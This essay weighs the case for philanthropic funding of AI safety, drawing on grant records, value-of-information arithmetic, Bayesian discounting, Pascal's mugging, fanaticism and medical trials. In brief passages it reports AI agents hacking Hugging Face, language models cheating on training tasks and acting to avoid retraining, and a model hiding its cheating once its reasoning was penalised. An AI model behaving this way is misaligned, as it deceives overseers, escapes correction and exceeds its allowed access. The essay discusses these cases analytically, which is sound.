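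In a footnote to his 2016 essay, he concedes that survivorship bias is possible, but argues that the examples did not come from a huge pool, since each of the philanthropists was already among the most prominent in their field. This reasonably answers the worry that for every lucky foundation there were thousands of unlucky ones. However, each of these foundations may have made many grants, and the footnote doesn't give the number that failed.

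In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford offered $1,500, later $2,000, to anyone who would compare large foundations' hits with the money they had spent. The project had stalled by August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000. Hurford also pointed out that hits-based giving with poor selection is random giving, which could easily do worse than the best global poverty charities.

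The best evidence that counts the failures comes from Development Innovation Ventures, a fund inside USAID, the American aid agency. It gave grants to 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012. Nine of them reached more than a million people, and five of those nine had good data on their effects. Michael Kremer and colleagues divided the total benefits of only these five, which included water treatment dispensers and cheap glasses, by the cost of the whole portfolio. They estimated at least $17 of social benefit for every dollar spent, as reported in the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*.

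Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics, co-founded the fund, so he had a stake in the result. But the method is conservative because it includes the costs of the other 36 innovations and counts their benefits as zero. The result makes it hard to argue that funders should back only projects that are sure to succeed.

The fund was very different from an AI safety funder, though. It offered small grants for pilots, larger ones for rigorous tests and the largest for expanding what had worked. According to the Center for Global Development, innovations that already had evidence behind them were more likely to reach a million people. The fund's record supports taking risks and then measuring the results.

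Coefficient Giving publishes some of its failures. Its grants for gene drives, a genetic technique that might reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, have advanced the science but not yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it supported campaigns for pandemic preparedness, but governments never provided most of the proposed funding. Many of its science grants finished without advancing their fields much, and others stalled. Its successes include early support for the protein designer David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and campaigns that persuaded over 2,700 companies to pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens.

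Neither list includes an AI safety grant. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) asserts that funders like Coefficient Giving have a strong record of starting organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. That may be right, but judging the record also requires counting the failures. In May 2026 the safety researcher Dan Braun planned to list ambitious projects in the field that had not worked out, to praise the people who had tried, but he dropped the idea because he was uncomfortable choosing whom to include without more analysis (*Dan Braun's Shortform*, 2026). In reply, Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, wrote that work on understanding the inner mechanisms of AI models had probably been bad for the field overall, because talented people could have been doing something else, though many of his colleagues would call the same work one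 of the field's main achievements.

### What a test is worth

An option that looks worse than the proven one can be worth investigating. Suppose a funder has $100 million. A proven programme would turn it into 500 units of good. An untested programme has a 10% chance of producing 2,000 units and a 90% chance of producing nothing, so its expected value is 200 units. If the funder can't learn more about the untested programme before choosing, the proven one is the better choice.

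Now suppose a study could show for certain whether the untested programme works. There is a 10% chance that it does, in which case the funder switches to it and gets 2,000 units. Otherwise the funder stays with the proven programme and gets 500. The expected total is 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 500 = 650 units, before the cost of the study. The extra 150 units, compared with funding the proven programme without a study, are the *value of information*. If results are proportional to spending and the funder pays for the study from the same $100 million, the study is worth buying at any price below about $23 million.

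The whole gain comes from the chance that the study changes the funder's mind. To do that, a favourable result must raise the untested programme's chance of working from 10% to more than 25%, because 25% of 2,000 is 500. This requires a *likelihood ratio* above 3, meaning that the result must be more than three times as likely if the programme works as if it doesn't. The table shows how quickly the gain shrinks when the study can give wrong results.

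| Study | Likelihood ratio of a favourable result | Expected total, before the study's cost |
|---|---|---|
| No study | – | 500 |
| Right 70% of the time | 2.3 | 500 |
| Right 80% of the time | 4 | 530 |
| Always right | unlimited | 650 |

A study that is right 70% of the time would be worth nothing here, because the funder would choose the proven programme whatever the result. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be far weaker evidence. With the likelihood ratio of about 1.05 from the earlier example, it would raise a 10% probability that safety work is effective to only 10.4%.

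In *The Moral Value of Information* (2017), the philosopher Amanda Askell argues that if two charities have the same expected value, the one with less evidence is the better investment, because the donor stands to learn more. She compares the charities to two coins, one untested and one that has landed heads about half the time in a million tosses. Most people would put the chance of heads at 50% for both, but five heads in a row should change their view of the untested coin much more.

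The condition of equal expected value is demanding. Askell (2019), in *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, accepts that a sceptic may need substantial positive evidence before expecting any programme to do much better than nothing. Such a sceptic would rarely assign an untested charity the same expected value as a proven one.

AI safety has some of the features that make exploring worthwhile. People are very uncertain about what works, and a good answer could guide billions of dollars. Open Philanthropy also found that its willingness to fund a cause affected which opportunities it learned about, so some early grants can be worth making because they show what there is to fund. But Askell points out that exploring works best when delay does little harm. People who expect transformative AI within a few years have the strongest reason to hurry, and they would also have the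 least time to use what they learn.

The value of information also depends on the question. A funder could reasonably pay for many more studies like the hidden-objective experiment, in which the researchers knew the right answer. But no available study provides evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 3 on whether AI safety work as a whole is lowering the chance of catastrophe. The value of information is therefore a good argument for funding particular experiments, but a weak one for funding the field's whole budget.

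### Is AI safety neglected and tractable?

Coefficient Giving uses importance, neglectedness and tractability to decide which long shots to fund. The three factors roughly multiply together, so even an enormous problem is a poor cause if extra money would achieve nothing. In November 2026 Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin that AI safety is neither neglected nor tractable.

Anthropic's valuation, which Davis cites, is weak evidence that safety is well funded. Berger and Oehlsen say that companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety, which is a reason to expect it to be underfunded. This makes sense for catastrophic risks, since the benefit of preventing a disaster would go to everyone, including the company's competitors. Berger and Oehlsen also note that climate science has tens of thousands of researchers, many more than AI safety.

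The argument from incentives is weaker for research that also pleases customers, but companies have much less reason to pay outsiders to investigate them. Even so, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to Stan, Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Here philanthropy paid for something useful that the market had not supplied, though this doesn't show how much the investigation reduced risk.

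Supporters of AI safety sometimes set a very high bar for no longer calling it neglected. In a 2023 discussion, *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, Jackson Wagner suggested that it would at least have to look like the global campaigns against climate change or the American military-industrial complex. AI safety is nowhere near that size, but an extra million dollars could stop being very useful long before the field grew that large.

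This already seems to be happening for large donations. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend because there are too few people to decide where it should go. Hazell estimates that there are perhaps 30 to 60 such people worldwide. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* appealed for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". All three are recruiting, and Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so they have some reason to stress the shortage of people. But if they are right, the problems are neglected while money is becoming less scarce, and a new grantmaker may add more than a new donor. Davis is partly right about neglectedness, but for different reasons from the one he gives.

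A donor can consider the work tractable without the robust technical plan that Davis says is missing. Partial progress might lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 200,000, the point at which the Resolution grant would match the bed nets. Much of the work also doesn't depend on solving alignment. Berger and Oehlsen describe grants for testing what models can do, preventing the theft of powerful models and developing policy, all of which could give governments and companies more warning or more time.

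Davis's complaint that safety research speeds up AI is harder to answer, because it means a grant can do harm. In Coefficient Giving's example of the two grants, the worst possible outcome was that a grant had no effect. If the risky grant also had a 5% chance of causing 10,000 deaths, its expected value would fall from 500 deaths prevented to zero. The low bar of 1 in 200,000 has the same weakness, because a project that might reduce the risk by that much might also increase it by more.

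A funder can reduce this danger by choosing projects that do little to make AI more capable, such as protecting models from theft or investigating incidents from outside AI companies. Companies also have less reason to fund these projects themselves. Davis's two objections therefore tend to apply to the same grants. Research that makes a model more useful to customers is the least neglected part of the field and also the most likely to speed up AI.

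## When should an argument from enormous stakes be discounted?

With eight billion lives at stake, the Resolution grant would match bed nets if it lowered the chance of extinction by only 1 in 200,000. Almost any optimistic guess about the grant's effect exceeds that figure. This should make a donor suspicious, because with stakes this large, a careless estimate will favour the grant as easily as a careful one.

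### Adjusting a rough estimate

Five years before his essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky argued against trusting such estimates. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he accepted that a rough estimate might be as likely to be too low as too high. But outstanding charities are rare, so error is usually the best explanation for an extraordinarily high estimate.

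Online reviews have the same problem. A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably no better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. To correct for this, the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

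For a charity, the site average becomes a *prior*, which is what the donor believed about the value of such donations before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the adjusted value is an average of the two, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a noisy estimate gets little weight:

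adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 unit of good per dollar and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a charity achieves 1,000. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1,000, the adjusted value is 1.001 ÷ 1.000001, or about 1.001, barely above the prior mean. If the error's standard deviation is only 10, the adjusted value is 11 ÷ 1.01, or about 10.9.

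The first answer seems reasonable, but the second is very odd, because the formula puts the charity at 10.9 when someone has measured it at 1,000, give or take 10 or so. The cause is the extremely thin tails of a normal distribution. A value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean, so under this prior 1,000 was practically impossible before anyone measured it. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, makes this its main objection. It argues that we don't know that extremely effective charities are virtually impossible, and that a prior this confident would have led to false predictions in the past.

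A *heavy-tailed* prior allows for rare but enormous successes. As a crude example, suppose that 999 charities in 1,000 achieve 1 unit per dollar and the remaining one achieves 1,000. The table shows how the same estimate of 1,000 changes each prior.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 2.6 |
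| 300 | 1.011 | 205 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 1,000 |

Under either prior, the roughest estimate barely changes the donor's view, so Karnofsky's basic point still holds. But under the heavy-tailed prior, a moderately good estimate can change the donor's mind. Karnofsky's later view that a few hits account for much of philanthropy's good implies a heavy-tailed prior. How much a donor should then discount an estimate depends on how common hits are, which the donor can't learn from the lists of famous successes.

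Karnofsky used the formula mainly to show how large the discount should be. Someone who multiplies a wild estimate by 1% may feel very cautious, but in the first example this would give 10, about ten times too high. Karnofsky did not want donors to run the formula, because he thought an honest intuition was often more accurate than a calculation full of guesses. He also trusted conclusions more when several unrelated lines of reasoning supported them. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes a similar attitude of hesitating more over an action when the reasoning behind it is less certain, even if the estimated probability is the same.

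But intuition can be a poor guide to new technology. In the comments on the 2011 essay, Amodei wrote that the existential risks he took seriously were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war. His company now publishes reports on the risk of catastrophe from its own models.

Asteroids are a useful comparison because the stakes are just as high and the probability is much lower. According to the reply to Karnofsky, an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once every hundred million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. A search costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent impact of that size and, by the reply's estimate, saved one life per $10,000. That estimate is rough and presumably assumes that people could have deflected an asteroid they found, but the probability comes from a physical record.

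The same reply cites an estimate, from a talk by Anna Salamon, that research on AI risk saves eight lives per dollar. At that rate, $1 billion would save eight billion lives, which is possible only if it were certain that everyone would die without the money and that the money would save them. The estimate may have been meant only for the first few dollars, but it still needs a much larger discount than the asteroid figure because the evidence behind it is weak. The discount isn't for a tiny probability, since the estimate assumes a probability of catastrophe far higher than one in a million.

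### Pascal's mugging

In a *Pascal's mugging*, someone exploits a person's willingness to act on tiny probabilities of enormous gains. Bostrom (2009) illustrates this with a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a larger sum the next day.

Pascal reasons well at first, giving the mugger perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. Then the mugger claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so he calculates an expected net gain of 99 days and hands it over.

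Arguably, Pascal's mistake was to name a probability before hearing the promise. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Karnofsky's formula has this effect. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has a standard error of X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). This is about 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.001 when X is 1,000, so larger promises count for less.

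But this protection comes from the same thin tails that made the formula reject an accurate measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that the right distribution for the mugger's case is neither normal nor *log-normal* (a heavier-tailed alternative that Karnofsky had suggested). If the tails are heavy enough, the formula again favors handing over the wallet. A donor who wants to stay open to rare, enormous successes therefore needs another reason to refuse the mugger.

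### Fanaticism

Some philosophers think expected value theory is right about such gambles, at least when the probabilities are what they seem. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life for certain with bed nets or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. *Fanaticism* is the view that for any sure good, and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble on it better.

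Wilkinson admits that this is very counterintuitive but doesn't trust the intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, subjects would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The feeling that a tiny chance can't matter may be the same kind of mistake.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why the view is hard to reject. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999. This looks like a good trade. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the chance that the ticket works is below 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

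Anyone who dislikes this ending has to reject one of the trades or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Rejecting a trade is harder than it sounds. Beckstead and Thomas start another sequence with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change raises the number saved to 10,000, except in 1% of successes, where it falls to 999. This is clearly an improvement. The next change raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998, and later changes continue the pattern. After 1,000 such improvements, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and a 90.1% chance of saving no one. People who think that no number of lives can make up for a fall in the chance of success from 10% to 9.9% must reject one of these improvements too.

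Two well-known ways to avoid fanaticism have strange results. One is to put an upper limit on value, but then the importance of ending poverty on Earth could depend on how many good things had already happened in remote galaxies. The other is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But a 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of countless slightly different lives, each very improbable, so under this rule people could have to ignore them all. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also concludes that trying to satisfy all the intuitions against fanaticism is untenable.

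Accepting fanaticism also has problems. A fanatic is vulnerable to the mugger and has to prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas call this being infinity-obsessed, and they don't claim to have a satisfying solution.

Donors can usually decide about AI safety without settling this dispute. Philosophers stipulate the probabilities in their examples, but donors have to estimate them, and even a committed fanatic should discount a poorly supported estimate. Ord made much the same point to Karnofsky when he said that maximising expected value was not very controversial, and that calculating it correctly was the hard part.

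### Two probabilities

Supporters of AI safety often reply that AI risk is nothing like Pascal's mugging because the probability isn't tiny. Ord puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, and the median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. These forecasts may be unreliable, but they would have to be too high by a factor of trillions for the true probability to be anywhere near Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion.

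However, the value of a donation depends on how likely it is to prevent the catastrophe, and that probability could be tiny even if the catastrophe were almost certain.

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 10%, that all safety work together removes a tenth of this risk, and that the Resolution grant accounts for a twentieth of that reduction. The grant then lowers the risk by 1 in 2,000. A donor who gave $1,000 of the $160 million would lower it by 1 in 320 million.

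EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that working on causes where one person has a small chance of affecting enormous stakes is not fundamentally different from voting. A single vote almost never decides a national election, but people don't usually think of voters as victims of a mugging. The comparison is fair to the extent that each person's chance is small mainly because so many people share the work. But a voter knows how votes turn into a result and which candidate the vote helps, while donors to AI safety know much less about how their donations affect the outcome and whether they help or harm.

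The calculation also depends on two fractions that I invented for illustration, a tenth and a twentieth, and nobody has good data for either. If safety work as a whole removed a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, the grant would lower the risk by 1 in 200,000 and do no more good than bed nets, even with the same forecast of a 10% risk.

The reply answers the charge that the danger is fanciful, but it doesn't show that the money helps. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* shows how easily the old problem can return. Its mugger wants a pint of beer and claims no magic powers. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it.

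### A case that counts only people alive today

*Longtermists* give great weight to the future of humanity, and many of them count the vast number of people who might live if humanity survives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley say governments don't need this argument to justify spending on preventing catastrophes. They use the method American agencies use for road safety. Agencies calculate the *value of a statistical life*, usually around $10 million, from how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death slightly.

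The simplest version of the calculation starts with the US population of about 330 million. Lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would save 330,000 lives in expectation, worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million each.

Shulman and Thornley are more cautious. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying if one occurs is at least 5 in 9. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade would then save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are valued at $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. A decade of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test.

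The value of a life and the discount rate come from standard government practice, but the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is Shulman and Thornley's own estimate. They ask readers to imagine many possible versions of the world, and claim that in at least 1 in 1,000 the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade. They call this a low bar and say that a full defence would take more space than they have. AI safety lacks this number, the amount by which the work reduces risk. On their figures, the measures would cost more than they are worth if the reduction were below about 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but that is more than a quarter of the total risk, which they put at about 1.85% per decade.

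Shulman and Thornley's case is stronger for pandemics, where they can use the historical record. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, even if no pandemic ever killed billions of people. They call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and AI accounts for at most about $10 billion of the proposed spending.

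By the same arithmetic, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. A philanthropist faces a much harder test. The United States may reasonably spend $7 million to save one of its citizens, but GiveWell can prevent a death for about $4,100, roughly 1,700 times less. AI safety could easily be a good use of American taxes and still save far fewer lives per dollar than bed nets.

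### Does a higher risk make safety work more valuable?

A philanthropist can try to close this gap by counting future generations. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, across a range of assumptions, a high risk of extinction makes it less important to reduce that risk. He says that people who count future generations and are pessimistic about extinction tend to think the high risk makes reducing it astronomically important.

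Saving humanity from one danger achieves much less if another will soon destroy it. Suppose, in a simple model, that the risk of extinction is the same in every century. If the risk is 20% and humanity survives this century, its expected span is five centuries, counting this one. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth 0.001 × 5 centuries, or about half a year of human history. If the risk is only 0.1%, the expected span is 1,000 centuries, and the same reduction is worth a whole century.

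Longtermists can answer that the risk is high now but will fall sharply once humanity has learned to handle dangerous technology, a view known as the *time of perils* hypothesis. If it is true, surviving the next century or two could be enormously valuable. But it is a bold claim about the distant future, and Thorstad thinks such claims need extensive argument. He objects to giving them a sizeable probability merely because nobody can rule them out. His critics reply that a probability close to zero is also a strong claim and that he hasn't justified it either, so the disagreement is again about the prior.

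None of this weakens Shulman and Thornley's argument, which counts only people alive today. Preventing their deaths is just as valuable whatever happens in later centuries.

### Not knowing whether a grant helps or harms

Discounting an estimate makes the expected benefit smaller, but this is less useful when a donor doesn't know whether the grant is good or bad. Greaves's *Cluelessness* starts with the trivial case of someone helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and those children affect countless others. The long-run effects are almost certainly much larger than the help itself, and nobody can predict them.

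Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. We have no more reason to expect any given unforeseeable effect from helping than from walking on, so these effects cancel out in expectation, though they won't in fact. Someone deciding whether to help can therefore go by the foreseeable effects.

The more troubling kind, which she calls complex cluelessness, arises when there are specific reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Muehlhauser's doubt about whether tighter AI regulation would lower the risk or raise it looks like an example. Because the reasons on the two sides aren't symmetric, a donor can't assume they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

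High stakes make this kind of uncertainty worse. Suppose a grant has a 50.1% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 and a 49.9% chance of raising it by the same amount. In expectation, the grant saves 1,600 lives, but if the two percentages are swapped, it leads to 1,600 more deaths. It is hard to imagine what evidence about AI policy would let a donor distinguish between the two cases.

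Bed nets have unpredictable effects too, because the children they save will grow up to have families, jobs and votes. But nets also have a large, well-measured benefit in the next few years. A donor who cares mainly about people alive now can reasonably rely on that benefit, but a strict longtermist would say that it is a small part of the nets' total effect, which may be harmful overall.

### Precaution

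The *precautionary principle* seems to avoid these calculations. It is usually stated as a rule that decision-makers should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. This suits AI safety quite well, because there is much better evidence of the problem than of results.

Unfortunately, the remedies can be threats too. Safety research may speed up AI, and Shulman and Thornley point out that very cautious regulation could cost people cures for diseases. A strict rule against taking serious risks could forbid both a pause in AI development and the decision not to pause. Worry about the worst outcomes can lead to even stranger places. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* asks its question in earnest, and its author remains agnostic about what to conclude. (Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might fear a long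 future full of suffering more than no future at all.)

Precaution is more useful for choosing between grants than for deciding whether to fund the field. A cautious funder can avoid work that speeds up AI and favour projects that are easy to stop. For example, it can stop paying for outside investigations of AI incidents if they prove useless, but it can't take back a published technique.

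## Can a published argument be evidence that a cause matters?

Donors mostly encounter the case for AI safety in essays, reports and books, and few donors can check all of the reasoning. A donor who can't follow the technical parts can still ask how likely it is that such a good argument would exist if its conclusion were false.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 5% chance that some danger is serious, then reads a persuasive essay arguing that it is. If the danger were serious, the chance of someone publishing an essay this good might be 90%. If it were not, the chance might still be 60%, because clever people often write persuasively for false conclusions. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the donor's initial odds of 1 to 19 by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 19, or about 7%, so the essay should make the donor only slightly more worried.

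Criticism can separate true claims from false ones much better. If 70% of true claims but only 10% of false ones would survive a determined attempt to refute them, survival has a likelihood ratio of 7. Approval from friendly reviewers adds very little evidence because they let most false claims through.

| What the donor learns | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A 5% belief becomes |
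|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has published a persuasive essay | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| The argument survived friendly review | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 6% |
| The argument survived hostile review | 70% | 10% | 7 | 27% |

Together, the essay and the hostile review would raise the belief to about 36%, if the survival rates also hold for claims backed by persuasive essays. A second essay repeating the same argument would add almost nothing.

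Surviving criticism is weak evidence for an argument if the critics had no real chance of succeeding. The argument may be too vague to refute, or the evidence against it may not exist yet. A donor who finds no rebuttal should check whether anyone competent has tried to write one.

### What should not persuade

Some features of an argument, such as its length, are as easy to produce for a false claim as for a true one, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. A long argument can even be weaker than a short one. If its conclusion depends on ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten hold is only about 35%. Ingenuity is mainly evidence of the writer's skill. A frightening story about a machine that kills everyone may help readers understand a claim, but a novelist could write the same story whether or not the claim was true.

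The size of the asserted stakes is not evidence either, since anyone can assert larger ones, though large stakes can be a good reason to investigate a claim. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, complain that once human extinction is under discussion, people can dismiss any present concern as small by comparison, however speculative the probability of extinction. This is a fair criticism of some arguments for AI safety.

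But the paper, which the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published, has a similar weakness. It describes another route to the collapse of civilisation, in which human rights violations erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats. It calls this about as plausible as misaligned AI but offers no evidence for the comparison.

### Trusting a theory before testing it

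Physicists have argued for years about how far to trust theories they can't yet test. *String theory*, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, has had confident supporters for more than three decades without experimental confirmation. The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks some of this confidence is reasonable. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, describes three observations that can make an untested theory more probable:

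- *No alternatives*: scientists have searched hard for a rival theory and found none.
- *Track record*: similar theories in the same field have usually passed their tests.
- *Unexpected explanations*: the theory turns out to explain things that it wasn't designed to explain.

All three observations support the theory indirectly, in the same way. Each is more likely if very few theories could fit the known facts, and in that case the one scientists have found is more likely to be right.

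None of the three is worth much alone. Scientists may have failed to find a rival to a theory because they weren't clever enough. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a theory has no rivals, and that if rivals exist, capable physicists would miss them 10% of the time and less capable ones 90% of the time. A failed search should raise the 20% to only 26% if the reader is 25% sure the physicists are capable, but to 58% if the reader is 90% sure.

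A good track record gives a reason for that trust, which is why Dawid wants at least two of the arguments together. He also requires that experiments have confirmed other theories in the field. Even then, he doesn't think the arguments can settle the matter. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass. Almost all physicists trusted it before experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012.

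Dawid gives no such status to elegance or to the gut feelings of famous physicists, because nobody can measure them properly and nobody has shown by observation that elegant theories tend to be right. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) runs into the same difficulty with supersymmetry, the theory that every known particle has a heavier partner. Many physicists take aesthetic arguments for the theory seriously, but those arguments are hard to represent as evidence.

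Many physicists think that Dawid allows too much. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, objects that a theory has "no alternatives" only under certain assumptions, which may be wrong. Supporters of string theory call it the only game in town, but supporters of its rival, loop quantum gravity, which Rovelli works on, say the same about their own theory. He also lists string theorists' failed predictions, including black holes at the CERN laboratory and new particles that its collider never found. Despite these failures, one leading string theorist put the probability that the theory is correct at 98.5%.

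SU(5), a theory that aimed to unify three of the four fundamental forces, is perhaps the best counterexample. According to *Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* (2019), it was elegant, built on some of the best physics ever done, and had no equally appealing rival. Theoretical arguments alone would have made it almost certain. But it implied that protons decay, and experiments found no sign of this. Dawid could reply that he never claimed certainty. Still, the Higgs boson is one success and SU(5) is one failure, and without a fuller count nobody knows how often such arguments succeed.

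Rovelli sharply distinguishes established theories, to which people entrust their lives, from tentative ones, to which he wouldn't entrust even his life savings. Relying only on established theories is a sensible standard for building bridges, but it is too strict for philanthropy, because a donor who followed it would never fund early medical research.

### Could AI safety meet Dawid's tests?

Applying the tests to AI safety requires a specific claim, for example that AI systems built with methods similar to today's could escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

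This claim has rivals, so it fails the no-alternatives test. One is that AI systems will pass through many stages of partial power, and that developers will find and fix problems along the way. A narrower version of the argument does better. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to show convincingly that their most capable models are safe, yet METR found Anthropic's attempt far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. But nobody has had long to develop methods for showing that a model is safe, so the failure is only weak evidence of danger.

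It also matters who looks for alternatives. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) warns that string theorists could use Dawid's arguments to justify their theory's dominance. If one large funder pays for much of a field and already believes the danger is real, researchers may have little reason to look for evidence that it isn't.

The track-record test is difficult because it depends on which theories count as similar. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) examines this problem in physics, where theorists have long distrusted theories that need finely tuned numbers. According to the paper, this preference has had real successes, but they don't support every use of it. Similarly, someone who correctly predicted how fast AI would improve may still be wrong about what it will do.

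The third test suits AI safety best. Writers worked out arguments about machines pursuing the wrong goals long before chatbots existed. Language models, which developers first trained to predict text, have since cheated on training tasks and acted strategically to avoid retraining. The arguments therefore apply to a kind of system that the writers didn't have in mind. Dawid would probably classify these findings as ordinary empirical evidence, because the arguments predict such behaviour. For a donor, such evidence is better than a pass on any of his tests.

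All of this concerns whether the problem is real. Dawid points out that physicists want knowledge for its own sake, while medical researchers want a cure that works. Donors to AI safety are more like medical researchers, since they want work that helps solve the problem.

### Parachutes and heart drugs

Mechanistic reasoning in medicine means using evidence about how the body works to predict that a treatment will work. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* distinguishes this from telling a compelling story about a mechanism. But even reasoning from real evidence can fail. The theory that oestrogen lowers fat in the blood led to a false prediction that it would prevent deaths from heart disease.

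The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is an alarming example. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the irregular beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives.

In 1987, 27 clinical centres began to test this in patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six irregular beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first gave them one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) to see whether it suppressed the beats. Only the patients for whom it worked entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo, as Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which it was.

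According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped giving both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

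The drugs had already suppressed the irregular heartbeats in all these patients. Every observed step in the argument was correct, but the conclusion was wrong. An AI safety technique could fail in the same way by reducing the bad behaviour researchers can see while making the system more dangerous. This seems to have happened on a small scale when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning during training. The model mentioned its cheating less often but probably cheated more.

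Doctors sometimes answer demands for trials by pointing out that nobody has ever needed one for the parachute. Scientific American recounts that Smith and Pell made this point as a joke in 2003, proposing that the most radical champions of evidence-based medicine take part in a placebo-controlled trial of parachutes. Researchers later ran a version of that trial. *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018) describes how 23 people jumped with either a parachute or an empty backpack from an aeroplane or helicopter that was on the ground, so the parachutes made no significant difference.

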